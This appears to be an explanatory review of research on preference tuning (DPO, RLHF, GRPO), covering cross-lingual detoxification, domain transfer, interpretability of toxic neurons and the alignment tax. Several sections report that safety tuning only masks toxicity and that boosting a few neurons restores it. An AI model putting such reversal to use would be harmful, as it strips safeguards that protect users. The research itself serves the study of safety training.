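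Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, in this case a separate multilingual one. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was on average as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely ones. The rise of about 26% for mGPT may reflect a loss of fluency, but it may also reflect the prompts. Around 40% of them contain toxic words, and after an abusive opening, more abuse is more predictable than a polite change of subject. Li and colleagues found that higher learning rates further reduced toxicity and raised perplexity, as would be expected if less toxic continuations are less predictable. On ordinary Wikipedia text, where there is no abuse to continue, the perplexity of GPT-2 medium rose by only about 8% after the same kind of training.

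The training showed little sign of weakening other abilities. In Vietnamese, Russian, Hindi and Chinese, the 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOM stayed within 0.7 points of its original scores on three standard tests. But this model had the lighter QLoRA training, and Li and colleagues did not run these tests on mGPT. Several models became more repetitive. In Aya-23's output, the share of distinct word pairs fell from 78% to 66%.

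A response can score low on toxicity and still be bad. One test prompt is a threat to kill gay people. In Spanish, the original mGPT continued it with an insult, while the tuned version turned it into a news report in which an official confirms the deaths of the young people. The news report contains no abusive words, but it is still a poor response to the threat.

### What DPO changed inside GPT-2

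Lee and colleagues investigated how DPO had made GPT-2 medium less toxic. The model represents each token as a list of 1,024 numbers, which passes through 24 layers. In each layer, attention first adds information from earlier tokens to these numbers. Then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds to them again, using 4,096 units called neurons.

Each neuron has two lists of its own. Its key vector $k_i$ determines when it responds, and its value vector $v_i$ determines what it adds. If $x$ is the token's current list, the whole block adds

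$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(k_i \cdot x)$$

The dot product $k_i \cdot x$ multiplies the two lists number by number and sums the results, so it is large when they point in a similar direction. The function $f$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns most negative ones into negative numbers near zero. Its output $m_i$ is the neuron's activation.

After the last layer, GPT-2 gives each token $w$ in its vocabulary a probability proportional to $\exp(e_w \cdot x)$, where $x$ is the list and $e_w$ is a vector for that token. A neuron that adds $m_i v_i$ to the list therefore multiplies this exponential by $\exp(m_i\, e_w \cdot v_i)$. If the activation $m_i$ is 2 and the dot product $e_w \cdot v_i$ is 1, the factor is about 7.4, before the model rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A value vector that points the same way as the vectors of swear words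 makes swearing more likely whenever its neuron is active.

To find such neurons, Lee and colleagues first trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal numbers as input, using 561,808 online comments labelled as toxic or not. The probe has one learned weight for each of the 1,024 positions in the list, and these weights define a direction along which toxic text scores higher. It correctly classified about 94% of the comments held back for checking. They then looked for the value vectors closest to that direction and checked which tokens each one promoted. One promoted swear words, another promoted words like "idiots" and "stupid", and a third promoted sexual terms.

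A probe can detect information that a model never uses, so the researchers tested whether these vectors affected the output. While GPT-2 was writing, they subtracted one of the vectors from its final list of numbers, and the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.305. Subtracting the probe's direction instead lowered it to 0.245. The vectors could therefore influence how toxic the text was, but the test did not show that DPO worked through them.

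DPO lowered the score to 0.208. Lee and colleagues found almost no difference between the parameters before and after DPO. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors pointing in the same direction, was above 0.99 throughout the model. The toxic value vectors were practically unchanged, but their neurons had become less active.

Small changes in earlier layers had caused this. Together they shifted the list $x$ in a consistent direction, so that it matched the toxic neurons' key vectors less well when it reached them. Lee and colleagues call this shift an offset. Much of it came from neurons that were nearly inactive. The changes to their value vectors mostly pointed the opposite way to the offset, but an inactive neuron has a slightly negative activation, and multiplying by a negative number reverses the direction. Thousands of these tiny changes therefore added up to the shift.

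### Bypassed, not removed

Training removes a behaviour if the model loses the components that produce it, and bypasses it if the components remain but normal prompts no longer activate them enough to matter. The unchanged value vectors suggest a bypass, but similar parameters are weak evidence on their own, since a tiny change in the parameters had just produced a large change in behaviour.

Lee and colleagues therefore tried to reverse the correction by making a few of the tuned model's toxic neurons respond more strongly, without further training. Toxicity returned to about its original level, while perplexity on ordinary text barely changed. The tuned model had kept the ability to write toxic text. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty encourages this, because training rewards the model for avoiding toxic text while changing as little else as possible.

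However, the reversal doesn't show that DPO worked by quieting those neurons, because making them respond more strongly could increase toxicity even if DPO had mainly acted elsewhere. Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, tested this in four models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). They ran each original model with the activations of its 256 most toxic neurons fixed at their average post-DPO values. If quieting these neurons explained the correction, toxicity should have fallen about as much as it did with DPO.

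| Model | Parameters | Original toxicity | With the toxic neurons quieted | With DPO | Share of DPO's effect explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.210 | 24% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.245 | 2.5% |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.191 | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.241 | 3% |

Most of the effect came from small shifts in activation across all the neurons. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of neurons, depending on the model, moved the text away from toxicity, while the rest moved it slightly towards toxicity. Of the neurons that helped, some had value vectors that pointed towards toxicity and now added less of it, while others had vectors that pointed the other way and now reduced it more.

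Yang and colleagues then set the helpful neurons in the original models to their post-DPO activations. This reduced toxicity by more than DPO in GPT-2 and Mistral and by almost as much in the other two. They had chosen these neurons for having shifted in the right direction, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. In a better test, which used no information from the tuned model, they changed the activations of 55% of neurons by 1% each, in whichever direction the probe indicated would reduce toxicity. This reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO in all four models, although the text matched real Wikipedia sentences slightly less well.

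This work corrects the account of how the bypass works but supports the claim that it exists. The value vectors again hardly changed, and Yang and colleagues describe the harmful abilities as "thinly masked". They think a small disturbance anywhere in a model might bring toxicity back. Whether further training does so is a separate question. Their results also make the drop in toxicity more credible, because they scored the text with a different classifier than Lee used.

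### Why English training affects other languages

Li and colleagues repeated the search for toxic neurons in mGPT, using a probe trained on English comments. Of the 100 value vectors closest to the probe's direction, 36 belonged to neurons that were active on the English test prompts. Many of these vectors promoted related words in several languages at once, including one that promoted words for sex in English, Spanish, Russian and Arabic. But the researchers could not name a theme for at least 12 of the 36, one of which mostly promoted single capital letters.

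When Li and colleagues lowered the activations of all 36 neurons, average toxicity across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032. When they raised the activations of four neurons associated with sex, the harmless opening "I want to" led to obscene text in Chinese, French and Spanish. DPO also lowered the average activation of the 36 neurons in every language, and the researchers concluded that this explains why the training carried over.

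The evidence does not fully support the conclusion. The 36 neurons clearly influence toxicity in many languages, but the researchers chose how much to change their activations, and DPO may have changed them much less. In GPT-2 medium, the most toxic neurons accounted for only 24% of DPO's effect when Yang and colleagues set those neurons to the activations DPO had produced. A similar test on mGPT would show how much of the transfer depends on the 36 neurons.

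A correction spread over the whole model could carry over just as well. *MetaSteer* (2026), which proposes a method of steering models, starts from the final list of numbers $h(x)$ that a model computes for a prompt $x$. The gap between the log-probabilities of a preferred next token $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$ is

$$\log \pi(y^+\mid x) - \log \pi(y^-\mid x) = h(x) \cdot (e_{y^+} - e_{y^-})$$

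This follows from the formula for token probabilities, because both tokens have the same normalizing constant, which cancels. The gap widens fastest when $h(x)$ moves in the direction $e_{y^+} - e_{y^-}$, which does not depend on the prompt. *MetaSteer* therefore treats DPO as adding roughly the same vector to the final list for every prompt. This is only an approximation, but it resembles the offset in GPT-2.

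If it holds for mGPT, training on English pairs also shifts the model's output on a Spanish or Hindi prompt. The size of the shift depends on how closely toxic words in that language align with English ones. Suppose training widens the logit gap between a harmless word and a toxic one by 3 in Spanish and by 1 in Hindi. The odds of the toxic word over the harmless one would fall by a factor of 20 in Spanish but only 2.7 in Hindi.

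Toxicity in mGPT fell most in Romance and Germanic languages such as Spanish, Italian and Dutch, and least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. To try to predict this difference, Li and colleagues took 200 test prompts in each language and checked how often the closest English prompt in the model's internal representation was the correct translation. They averaged this accuracy over all layers. Languages with higher accuracy had larger percentage falls in toxicity. The correlation was 0.73 in mGPT, 0.59 and 0.66 in the two BLOOM models, and 0.78 in Llama 2.

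A correlation of 0.73 means the measure accounts for about half of the variation between languages. A developer can use it to estimate where English feedback will carry over, with only translated sentences. The correlation doesn't establish the cause. The four languages with the smallest falls also had the least text in mGPT's original training, and most of them differ from English in script and grammar. Script can't be the whole explanation, because Czech uses the Latin alphabet.

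Other research finds components that several languages share. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) reports that Germanic and Romance languages have more neurons in common, while languages with non-Latin scripts have more specialised ones. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for facts. Switching off neurons identified with English prompts in a 7-billion-parameter model made it less accurate in nearly all of the five other languages tested.

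In *SEDATE*, Basu, Das and colleagues (2026) searched separately in seven languages for neurons that respond to aggressive text, which is a fairer test than starting from English alone. In models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, they found some neurons that all seven languages shared. Controlling these neurons while a model was writing also made its output safer in four languages not used in the search. But the aggressive texts were machine translations from English, which may have made the languages look more alike. The method also steers text away from aggression in other ways and sometimes substitutes a fixed refusal, so the improvement can't be attributed to the neurons alone.

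### Languages and tasks where transfer is weaker

Perspective API limited the choice of languages to those it supports, all of which have a fair amount of text available. The average over 17 languages therefore leaves out the languages where transfer would probably be weakest.

Results on refusing harmful requests suggest how large the gap might be. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), after baseline DPO training on requests in several languages, Qwen3-8B still complied with 9% of harmful requests in Italian, 23% in Javanese and 95% in Swahili. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 complied with 53% in Swahili and at most 10% in every other language shown. Refusing harmful requests is a different task from avoiding toxic words, and Li and colleagues note that earlier studies found limited transfer of refusal even to Chinese, which has plenty of training text. To avoid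 toxic words in another language, a model trained in English may need its internal representations of those words to be close to those of their English equivalents, but to refuse a request it must also recognise what the request is for.

English-only training for refusals can still carry over to other languages. *One Anchor for All* (2026) reports that such training improved safety in unseen languages in models that handle both images and text. The training updated only neurons that several languages shared. The safety examples were in English, but the researchers had to use other languages to find those neurons.

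The training method matters as well. Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification*, fine-tuned Aya Expanse, with 8 billion parameters, on 300 neutral sentences in one language at a time. Its average toxicity over seven languages had been 23 on a scale of 0 to 100. Training in Spanish lowered this by 10 points and training in German by 9, but training in English raised it by 2. (The paper's text credits English with a small improvement, but in its table that figure belongs to Arabic.)

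Toxicity rose slightly in English too, so there was no correction to carry over to the other languages. Beniwal and colleagues trained the model only to imitate neutral text, whereas DPO also used toxic continuations and made them less likely. DPO also had about 80 times as many examples, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered more.

*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) concludes that safety training does not transfer reliably between languages. It also warns that reducing toxicity can suppress legitimate dialect and discussion of identity, and calls for tests that do more than translate English prompts. Some of the prompts used for mGPT were written for particular cultures, but Li and colleagues did not analyse how much culture-specific toxicity had fallen. Training on English pairs would be least likely to help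 with insults that have no English equivalent, and an automatic classifier could easily miss them too.

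## From one subject to another: tests on 7- and 8-billion-parameter models

In the mGPT experiment, the language changed but the task stayed the same. Developers more often face a change of subject within one language, because they have feedback on one kind of text and want to use the model on another. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tests how well preference tuning works after such a change. The researchers trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B (8 billion parameters) and Olmo 3 7B (7 billion) on human preferences from one domain, the source, then tested them on that domain and on another, the target.

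One test switched from Reddit posts to news articles, as OpenAI's test did in 2020. Another switched from questions on a Reddit forum for engineers to questions on a cooking forum. A later version of the paper added a third test, which switched from requests for help with cybercrime to requests involving violence and physical harm.

Most of the models first went through supervised fine-tuning and then through one of five kinds of preference tuning, including DPO and PPO. Another of the five was GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a form of reinforcement learning that does without PPO's value function. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and an answer with score $r_i$ receives

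$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely.

### Reading the generalisation gap

For summaries and questions, GPT-5-nano, a small commercial model from OpenAI, compared each answer with a reference written by a person. Karouzos and colleagues define the generalisation gap as

$$\text{gap} = \text{win rate on the source} - \text{win rate on the target}$$

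A gap of zero means that the model did equally well, or equally badly, on both subjects. After training on Reddit summaries and preferences with DPO, Olmo won 40.7% of its comparisons on Reddit and 41.7% on news, a gap of −1 point. Llama had a gap of 19 points after supervised fine-tuning on both kinds of summary and DPO on the Reddit preferences, but it did far better than Olmo on both subjects, winning 87.7% on Reddit and 68.5% on news.

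The two win rates are also measured against different references, and one set may be easier to beat. When Llama was trained only on the news sites' own highlights, it still won more often on Reddit (66.2%) than on news (54.9%). Poor transfer from Reddit to news can't explain that 11-point gap, because there was no Reddit training.

The table shows win rates on summaries for models trained only on Reddit data.

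| Training on Reddit | Llama, Reddit | Llama, news | Gap | Olmo, Reddit | Olmo, news | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 | 41.8% | 39.1% | 2.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 | 43.1% | 39.0% | 4.1 |
| Then DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 | 40.7% | 41.7% | −1.0 |
| Then RLHF with PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 | 48.2% | 41.7% | 6.5 |
| Then RLHF with GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 | 51.1% | 42.8% | 8.3 |

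Karouzos and colleagues conclude from Llama's gaps that DPO specialises too much in its source domain, while GRPO avoids this. They attribute the difference to DPO repeatedly reinforcing whatever distinguishes the preferred answers in a fixed set of pairs, whereas GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, trains on the model's own answers, which change as it learns.

The news scores don't support such a sharp contrast, since the three Llama models are within two points of one another. DPO's gap is large because it did so well on Reddit, and PPO's is negative partly because Llama lost 15 points on Reddit. The researchers attribute that loss partly to forgetting and to PPO's instability. A developer who cared about both subjects would choose the DPO model, even though it has the largest gap in the table.

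### How much of the Reddit feedback reached the news

A more direct measure of transfer is the change in win rate when DPO on the Reddit preferences followed supervised fine-tuning. Karouzos and colleagues tested this from three starting points for each model, and the changes below are differences between their win rates.

| Model | Summaries used for fine-tuning | Change on Reddit | Change on news |
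|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Reddit | +30.3 | +22.0 |
| Llama | Reddit and news | +26.2 | +11.2 |
| Llama | News | +1.6 | +1.9 |
| Olmo | Reddit | −2.4 | +2.7 |
| Olmo | Reddit and news | +46.3 | +26.5 |
| Olmo | News | +51.4 | +22.2 |

In four of the six cases, DPO greatly improved the Reddit summaries, and the news summaries improved 43% to 73% as much. In the other two, it had almost no effect on either subject. The four successful cases are the study's best evidence that human feedback on one subject can improve answers on another.

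It is much less clear why the feedback worked in some cases and not in others. Llama gained most when it had first learned from Reddit summaries, but Olmo gained almost nothing from that starting point. When Olmo had learned only from news, the same preference pairs raised it from 40% to 91% on Reddit. These differences may not come from the models themselves, because their supervised fine-tuning used different settings, including a learning rate eight times higher for Olmo. Karouzos and colleagues also report only one result for each combination, so repeating the tests with different random seeds might change the pattern.

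Other work also finds that the outcome of DPO depends on the fine-tuning before it. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, trying many weightings of the words in the prompt and the words in the answer. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning counts only the answer. Models trained with a better-chosen weighting were also better starting points for DPO, but the tests were general benchmarks and did not separately measure the effect of a change of subject.

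The order of fine-tuning matters too. Llama won 56% of its news comparisons after learning from news summaries and then Reddit ones, but only 35% after the reverse order. Oddly, finishing on news made the news summaries worse. Karouzos and colleagues think that early exposure to news gives the model a stable foundation, while late exposure damages the summarising skill it learned from Reddit. After fine-tuning on news, then Reddit, and then DPO on the Reddit preferences, Llama won 92% of its Reddit comparisons and 66% of its news comparisons.

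### Engineers' answers to cooks' questions

On the question task, almost every gap was within 8 points of zero. Karouzos and colleagues infer that the qualities of a helpful answer, such as clarity and directness, carry over from engineering to cookery more easily than the style of a news summary does.

But there was little improvement to carry over. The base version of Llama won 55% of its comparisons on engineering questions. Supervised fine-tuning on engineers' answers raised this to 61%, and DPO on the preferences left it at 61%. On cookery, the three figures were 61%, 60% and 61%. Because the preferences didn't improve answers to engineering questions, this test can't show whether such an improvement would carry over to cookery.

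The win rates also did not capture a difference in how the models answered. One user asked whether the chopped vegetables under a roasting turkey were there for flavour. The base model said they flavoured the gravy. After DPO on engineering preferences, Llama explained that they stop the bird sticking, soak up fat and prevent smoke and flare-ups, much as an engineer might describe a safety feature.

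To see how much this mattered, Karouzos and colleagues told GPT-5-nano to judge as a culinary expert and mark down engineering jargon. The new instructions lowered Llama's win rate by 3 points after supervised fine-tuning on engineering answers and by 4 after DPO. These drops are small, given that the judge had been told to penalize the fault the researchers suspected.

### An earlier result on RLHF

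Before this study, the main evidence on the subject came from *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023). It followed two base models through supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and RLHF, on summarisation and instruction-following tasks. RLHF generalised better than supervised fine-tuning, especially on inputs very different from the training data, but it made the models' answers much less varied.

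The 2026 results make the first finding look less general. Karouzos and colleagues compared PPO with supervised fine-tuning for Llama and Olmo on two unfamiliar subjects, news and cookery. On news, PPO was far ahead for Llama (60% against 36%) and slightly ahead for Olmo (42% against 39%). On cookery, it was behind by 2 points for Llama and 6 for Olmo. This partly agrees with Kirk and colleagues, since the move from Reddit posts to news is the larger change. DPO did about as well as PPO for Llama on news, so the advantage over imitation doesn't seem to need reinforcement learning.

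### From cybercrime to violence

The safety score is the percentage of a model's replies to harmful requests that an automatic moderation tool from OpenAI classified as safe. The base version of Llama scored 38% on cybercrime and 33% on violence. Olmo scored 36% and 48%.

After supervised fine-tuning on safe replies about cybercrime, both models scored only 39% to 42% on violence. Karouzos and colleagues conclude from this that refusing one kind of request does not carry over to the other. But some of their other results suggest that the training often failed even on the subject it covered. For example, GRPO with a reward model trained on the cybercrime preferences reached just 44% on cybercrime and 40% on violence.

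Where training did work on cybercrime, it also worked on violence. The researchers also tried KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation), which learns from single answers marked good or bad rather than from pairs. Used directly on Olmo's base version, KTO raised the score on violence from 48% to 76%, slightly above its score on cybercrime. DPO used in the same way reached 58% on violence and 55% on cybercrime.

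### Preferred answers from a larger model

A developer may have plenty of prompts from a new domain but no human judgements of the answers. Pseudo-labelling fills the gap with a larger model, called the teacher. Karouzos and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has 70 billion parameters, as follows:

1. The teacher writes three answers to each prompt from the target domain.
2. Each of these becomes the preferred answer in a pair, and the answer that came with the dataset becomes the rejected one.
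3. The small model imitates the teacher's answers in supervised fine-tuning.
4. Preference tuning then uses the pairs.

On news, this raised Llama's win rate to 83.37%, compared with 15.96% for the base model. The base model is a weak comparison because it had no training in summarising. Llama scored 55% after training on the news sites' highlights and 68.5% in the best run without a teacher, so the teacher's contribution is closer to 15 points than 67.

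The 83% came from step 3 alone. DPO on the pairs lowered it to 78.5%, and none of the other four methods raised it. In the safety test, a further round of DPO seriously damaged one model, Olmo. Its replies to violent requests were 96% safe after it had imitated the teacher's replies, but only 63% safe after DPO on the teacher's pairs. KTO did not cause this damage. A likely reason for the drop is that the DPO loss can fall while both answers in a pair become less likely, which leaves more probability for other replies.

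It is hard to call any of this human feedback generalising, because no person compared the answers and the recipe used none of the Reddit, engineering or cybercrime preferences. In the news pairs, the human-written text was always the rejected one. The small model was mainly copying a teacher about nine times its size, so human judgement could reach it only through whatever feedback had shaped that teacher. Only the 68.5% figure bears on human feedback, because Llama reached it using people's judgements of Reddit summaries, along with ordinary news summaries that nobody had rated.

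Pseudo-labelling may still be sensible for a developer who only wants good summaries, and it needs little data. After supervised fine-tuning on a tenth of the teacher's output, covering some 29,000 articles, Llama's win rate was 83.7%, as good as with all of the output.

To test whether the benefit came from the teacher's quality or from training on the right subject, Karouzos and colleagues had the teacher summarise Reddit posts instead. A Llama model that imitated those summaries won only 44% of its comparisons on news, rising to 63% after DPO. They therefore attribute most of the benefit to training on the right subject.

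The reported figures complicate this conclusion. The model taught on news won 96% of its comparisons on Reddit, while the one taught on Reddit won 72% there. If the match of subject were the main cause, the second model should have done better. Summary length may explain the gap. Articles are longer than posts, so the teacher may have written longer summaries of them, and the win rates aren't corrected for length. However, the judge was told that summaries should be concise, which should have limited the effect. The amount of data doesn't explain the gap, because the model taught on a tenth of the news summaries still won 93%.

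### The loss of variety

To measure variety, Karouzos and colleagues had each version of Llama write 16 summaries for each of 500 prompts. A program turned each summary into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The researchers took the average similarity between summaries of the same text and subtracted it from 1, so a score near 0 means that all 16 had nearly the same meaning.

| Training data | Method | Win rate on news | Variety |
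|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Supervised fine-tuning | 36.1% | 0.46 |
| Reddit | Then DPO | 58.1% | 0.24 |
| Reddit | Then PPO | 59.7% | 0.21 |
| Reddit | Then GRPO | 58.8% | 0.35 |
| Reddit and news | Supervised fine-tuning | 57.3% | 0.31 |
| Reddit and news | Then DPO on Reddit preferences | 68.5% | 0.21 |
| Teacher's news summaries | Supervised fine-tuning | 83.4% | 0.07 |
| Teacher's news summaries | Then DPO | 78.5% | 0.07 |
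| Teacher's news summaries | Then GRPO | 80.2% | 0.25 |

In the Reddit rows, every kind of preference tuning reduced variety, which is consistent with the findings of Kirk and colleagues. The new result is in the teacher's rows, where imitation alone reduced variety to 0.07, lower than any form of RLHF in the table. The source of the training text can therefore matter more than the training method.

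After that, GRPO raised variety to 0.25 and lowered the win rate by only 3 points. Karouzos and colleagues credit the model's practice on its own answers and the KL penalty, which they think kept it from adopting the teacher's templates. Their explanation of the penalty's role is hard to accept, because the penalty keeps the model close to a reference model, which in this case had just learned those templates.

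Summaries of different articles also resembled each other. The summaries of articles about food fads, a Greek island and video technology in football all began "The article discusses" and continued with what the author described or advised. The researchers found this pattern in about 10% of the summaries from models trained on the teacher's answers and 0.2% of those written by people. The teacher used it 10.5% of the time, so the small model had learned to use it almost exactly as often. The researchers call this a collapse, which is a strong word for a pattern found in one summary in ten. However, a search for exact phrases misses close variants, so the true share may be higher.

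Less variety may be an advantage for news summaries. The 16 summaries of an article contradicted one another less often after training on the teacher's answers, and a reader normally sees only one of them. But they could all repeat the same mistake, and the study had no separate check of accuracy. The loss of variety would matter more for fiction or brainstorming, where Karouzos and colleagues recommend fine-tuning on a mixture of both domains.

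### How reliable the judges were

The researchers checked GPT-5-nano's judgments against people's on the question task only. Three volunteers judged 60 pairs of answers about engineering, and three judged 60 about cookery. Excluding ties, each volunteer agreed with GPT-5-nano between 62% and 80% of the time. Volunteers agreed with one another 69% of the time on engineering and 77% on cookery, so they agreed with GPT-5-nano about as often as with each other.

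Part of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected from how often each judge picks each side. The volunteer with 80% agreement had a kappa of only 0.30, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 71%. That can happen when both judges favour the same side most of the time. Across the six volunteer-and-judge comparisons, kappa ranged from 0.22 to 0.55, which is modest. The volunteers also needed no knowledge of engineering or cookery, so they may have missed errors that an expert would catch.

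For summaries, where the largest effects appeared, Karouzos and colleagues relied on earlier studies that had checked GPT-4 as a judge, not GPT-5-nano. This matters most for pseudo-labelling. In a sample of 200 pairs, GPT-5-nano chose the teacher's news summary over the site's own highlights 96.5% of the time, which the researchers took as proof that the teacher's summaries were better. But the small model's 83% also came from GPT-5-nano's comparisons with the sites' highlights. If GPT-5-nano is biased towards the style of large chat models, both numbers are too high. OpenAI's labellers in 2020 also found the highlights easy to beat, so the preference may be partly right, but the size of the lead is uncertain.

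The moderation tool used for safety only checks a reply for harmful content. The researchers limited replies to 128 tokens, and a reply could turn harmful after that. A model that refused everything, or wrote harmless nonsense, would score 100%. The teacher had instructions to decline and then offer something useful, but the safety score doesn't measure the useful part or whether the tuned models would also refuse harmless requests.

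## From 13 million to 72 billion parameters: what correction costs at each size

Training a model on human feedback can make it worse at tasks the feedback did not cover. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT got worse at reading comprehension and translation until OpenAI mixed pretraining text into the updates. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) measured how this loss, known as the alignment tax, varies with model size. The Anthropic team applied RLHF to models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

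### Small models lost ability and large ones gained

Crowdworkers talked to a model and chose between two replies at each turn. In some conversations they asked for help and chose the more helpful reply. In others they tried to get the model to say something harmful and chose the more harmful reply, which was treated as the worse one in training.

Bai and colleagues compared the tuned models with their untuned versions on seven standard tests, including HellaSwag, TriviaQA (factual questions without answer choices) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of school and professional subjects). They ran the tests both zero-shot, with no sample questions in the prompt, and few-shot, with several.

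Bai and colleagues report that tuning severely lowered the small models' scores on a wide variety of tests. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better zero-shot than before and about the same few-shot. TriviaQA was the only test on which they did not improve. Canale (2026) estimates in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* that this tuning reduced ability only in models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters.

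Tuning helped the large models only when the prompt had no sample questions, which show a model what sort of answer to give. So tuning probably made these models better at recognising a task without adding much to what they knew. TriviaQA, the exception, fits this explanation, because a model that has never learned a fact can't supply it, however well it understands the question.

Bai and colleagues suspect that large models kept their abilities because they forget less when they learn something new. The feedback may also have been harder for small models to use. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, and a reward model trained on only one of them did much worse than chance at judging the other. Larger reward models learned both from a mixture and were less sensitive to its proportions. Most of the feedback was also on replies from models with 52 billion parameters, and those replies were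 probably better than anything the smallest models could produce.

Truthfulness followed a similar pattern. RLHF raised the large models' scores on TruthfulQA, and the gain grew with size. OpenAI also found that tuning made the largest InstructGPT model far more truthful but barely improved the smallest. Bai and colleagues warn that studying only small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones, though studying only large models could just as easily mislead about small ones.

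Tuning does not always make small models worse at general reasoning. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) tuned Qwen2.5 models with several methods and tested them on HellaSwag and two other tests of general reasoning. The 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 59.3% before tuning, and every tuned version stayed within 0.3 points of that.

But Li's tuning was short and narrow. It started from models that had already learned to follow instructions, and its data came entirely from school mathematics problems, with no human preferences. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to be a helpful and harmless assistant might therefore still carry a tax. Still, Li's result shows that the tax depends on how much the tuning changes the model as well as on the number of parameters.

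### Averaging the model before and after tuning

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, tracked the alignment tax as it grew in OpenLLaMA-3B. They first fine-tuned the model on chatbot conversations, then used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. In their main method, the model generated several answers to each prompt, a reward model selected the best one, and they trained the model on that answer, repeating the cycle many times. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse, while scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell.

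One remedy needs no further training. If $\theta_0$ stands for the model's parameters before RLHF and $\theta_1$ for those afterwards, the averaged model has the parameters

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_0 + \lambda\,\theta_1$$

with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. A parameter that moved from 0.50 to 0.54 during tuning becomes 0.52 when $\lambda$ is a half. A developer can make several such mixtures from the same two models, test each one, and keep the best compromise.

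Lin and colleagues compared averaging with stopping early, penalizing changes to the parameters or the outputs, and LoRA, which like QLoRA trains only added parameters. Every method they tried lost some of the reward, but averaging kept more of it than nearly all the others for the same loss of ability.

Averaging also compared well with replaying pretraining text, a method similar to the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT. Even with four times as much replayed text as RLHF data, replay did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks. That much text was still only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data, so it covered very little of what the model had learned. Many developers of small models cannot use replay anyway, because they start from open models whose pretraining text is not public.

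It is surprising that averaging works, since the midpoint between two good sets of parameters could easily be a bad set. Lin and colleagues offer an explanation based on a simplified classifier. Suppose each model relies on a set of clues, any of which may fail. If the two models share some tasks but use partly different clues, their average can draw on both sets of clues and is less likely to fail.

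Averaging should help most in the early layers, which do work that nearly every task needs, such as representing word meanings. When the researchers averaged only those layers, the reward and the benchmark scores both improved. Dividing the model into several blocks of layers, each with its own $\lambda$, worked better than using a single value throughout. The method also worked on Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, and with DPO tuning. The theory describes classifiers, though, so it is at best a rough guide to models that write text.

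### How the cost of a correction grows with size

Besides incurring the alignment tax, correcting a model takes training, and Canale measured how the amount needed changes with model size. He published his plan, code and decision rules before looking at the test results, which protects against choosing an analysis to suit the outcome. He worked alone on a budget of about $360, and his preprint has not been peer reviewed.

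Canale fixes a target, such as at most 10% false answers, and calls the effort needed to reach it the burden. He assumes that it follows a power law,

$$B(N) = a\,N^{\alpha}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $a$ sets the overall level and $\alpha$ sets how fast the burden grows. If $\alpha$ is 1, the burden grows in proportion to the model, so a model with ten times the parameters takes ten times the compute to correct. Pretraining compute also grows in proportion to $N$ when the amount of text stays the same, so the correction then takes a constant share of it. Below 1 the share falls as models grow, and above 1 it rises.

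For one of the faults, risky answers, he estimates $\alpha$ at 0.48. A tenfold larger model then needs

$$10^{0.48} \approx 3.0$$

times as much compute. But each training example costs ten times as much to process in the larger model, so the number of examples changes by a factor of

$$\frac{10^{0.48}}{10} = 10^{-0.52} \approx 0.30$$

If a 1-billion-parameter model needed 1,000 examples, a 10-billion-parameter model would need about 300. A team that pays people to judge answers would care more about the number of examples than about the compute.

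Canale tested the seven base versions of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on questions with two possible answers, (A) and (B), and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two letters. He trained every size with the same QLoRA recipe, which updates only an adapter, a small set of added parameters. The burden was the amount of training a model needed to reach the target, provided it still met the target at the next check. A model that lost more than 2 points on MMLU during training did not count as corrected.

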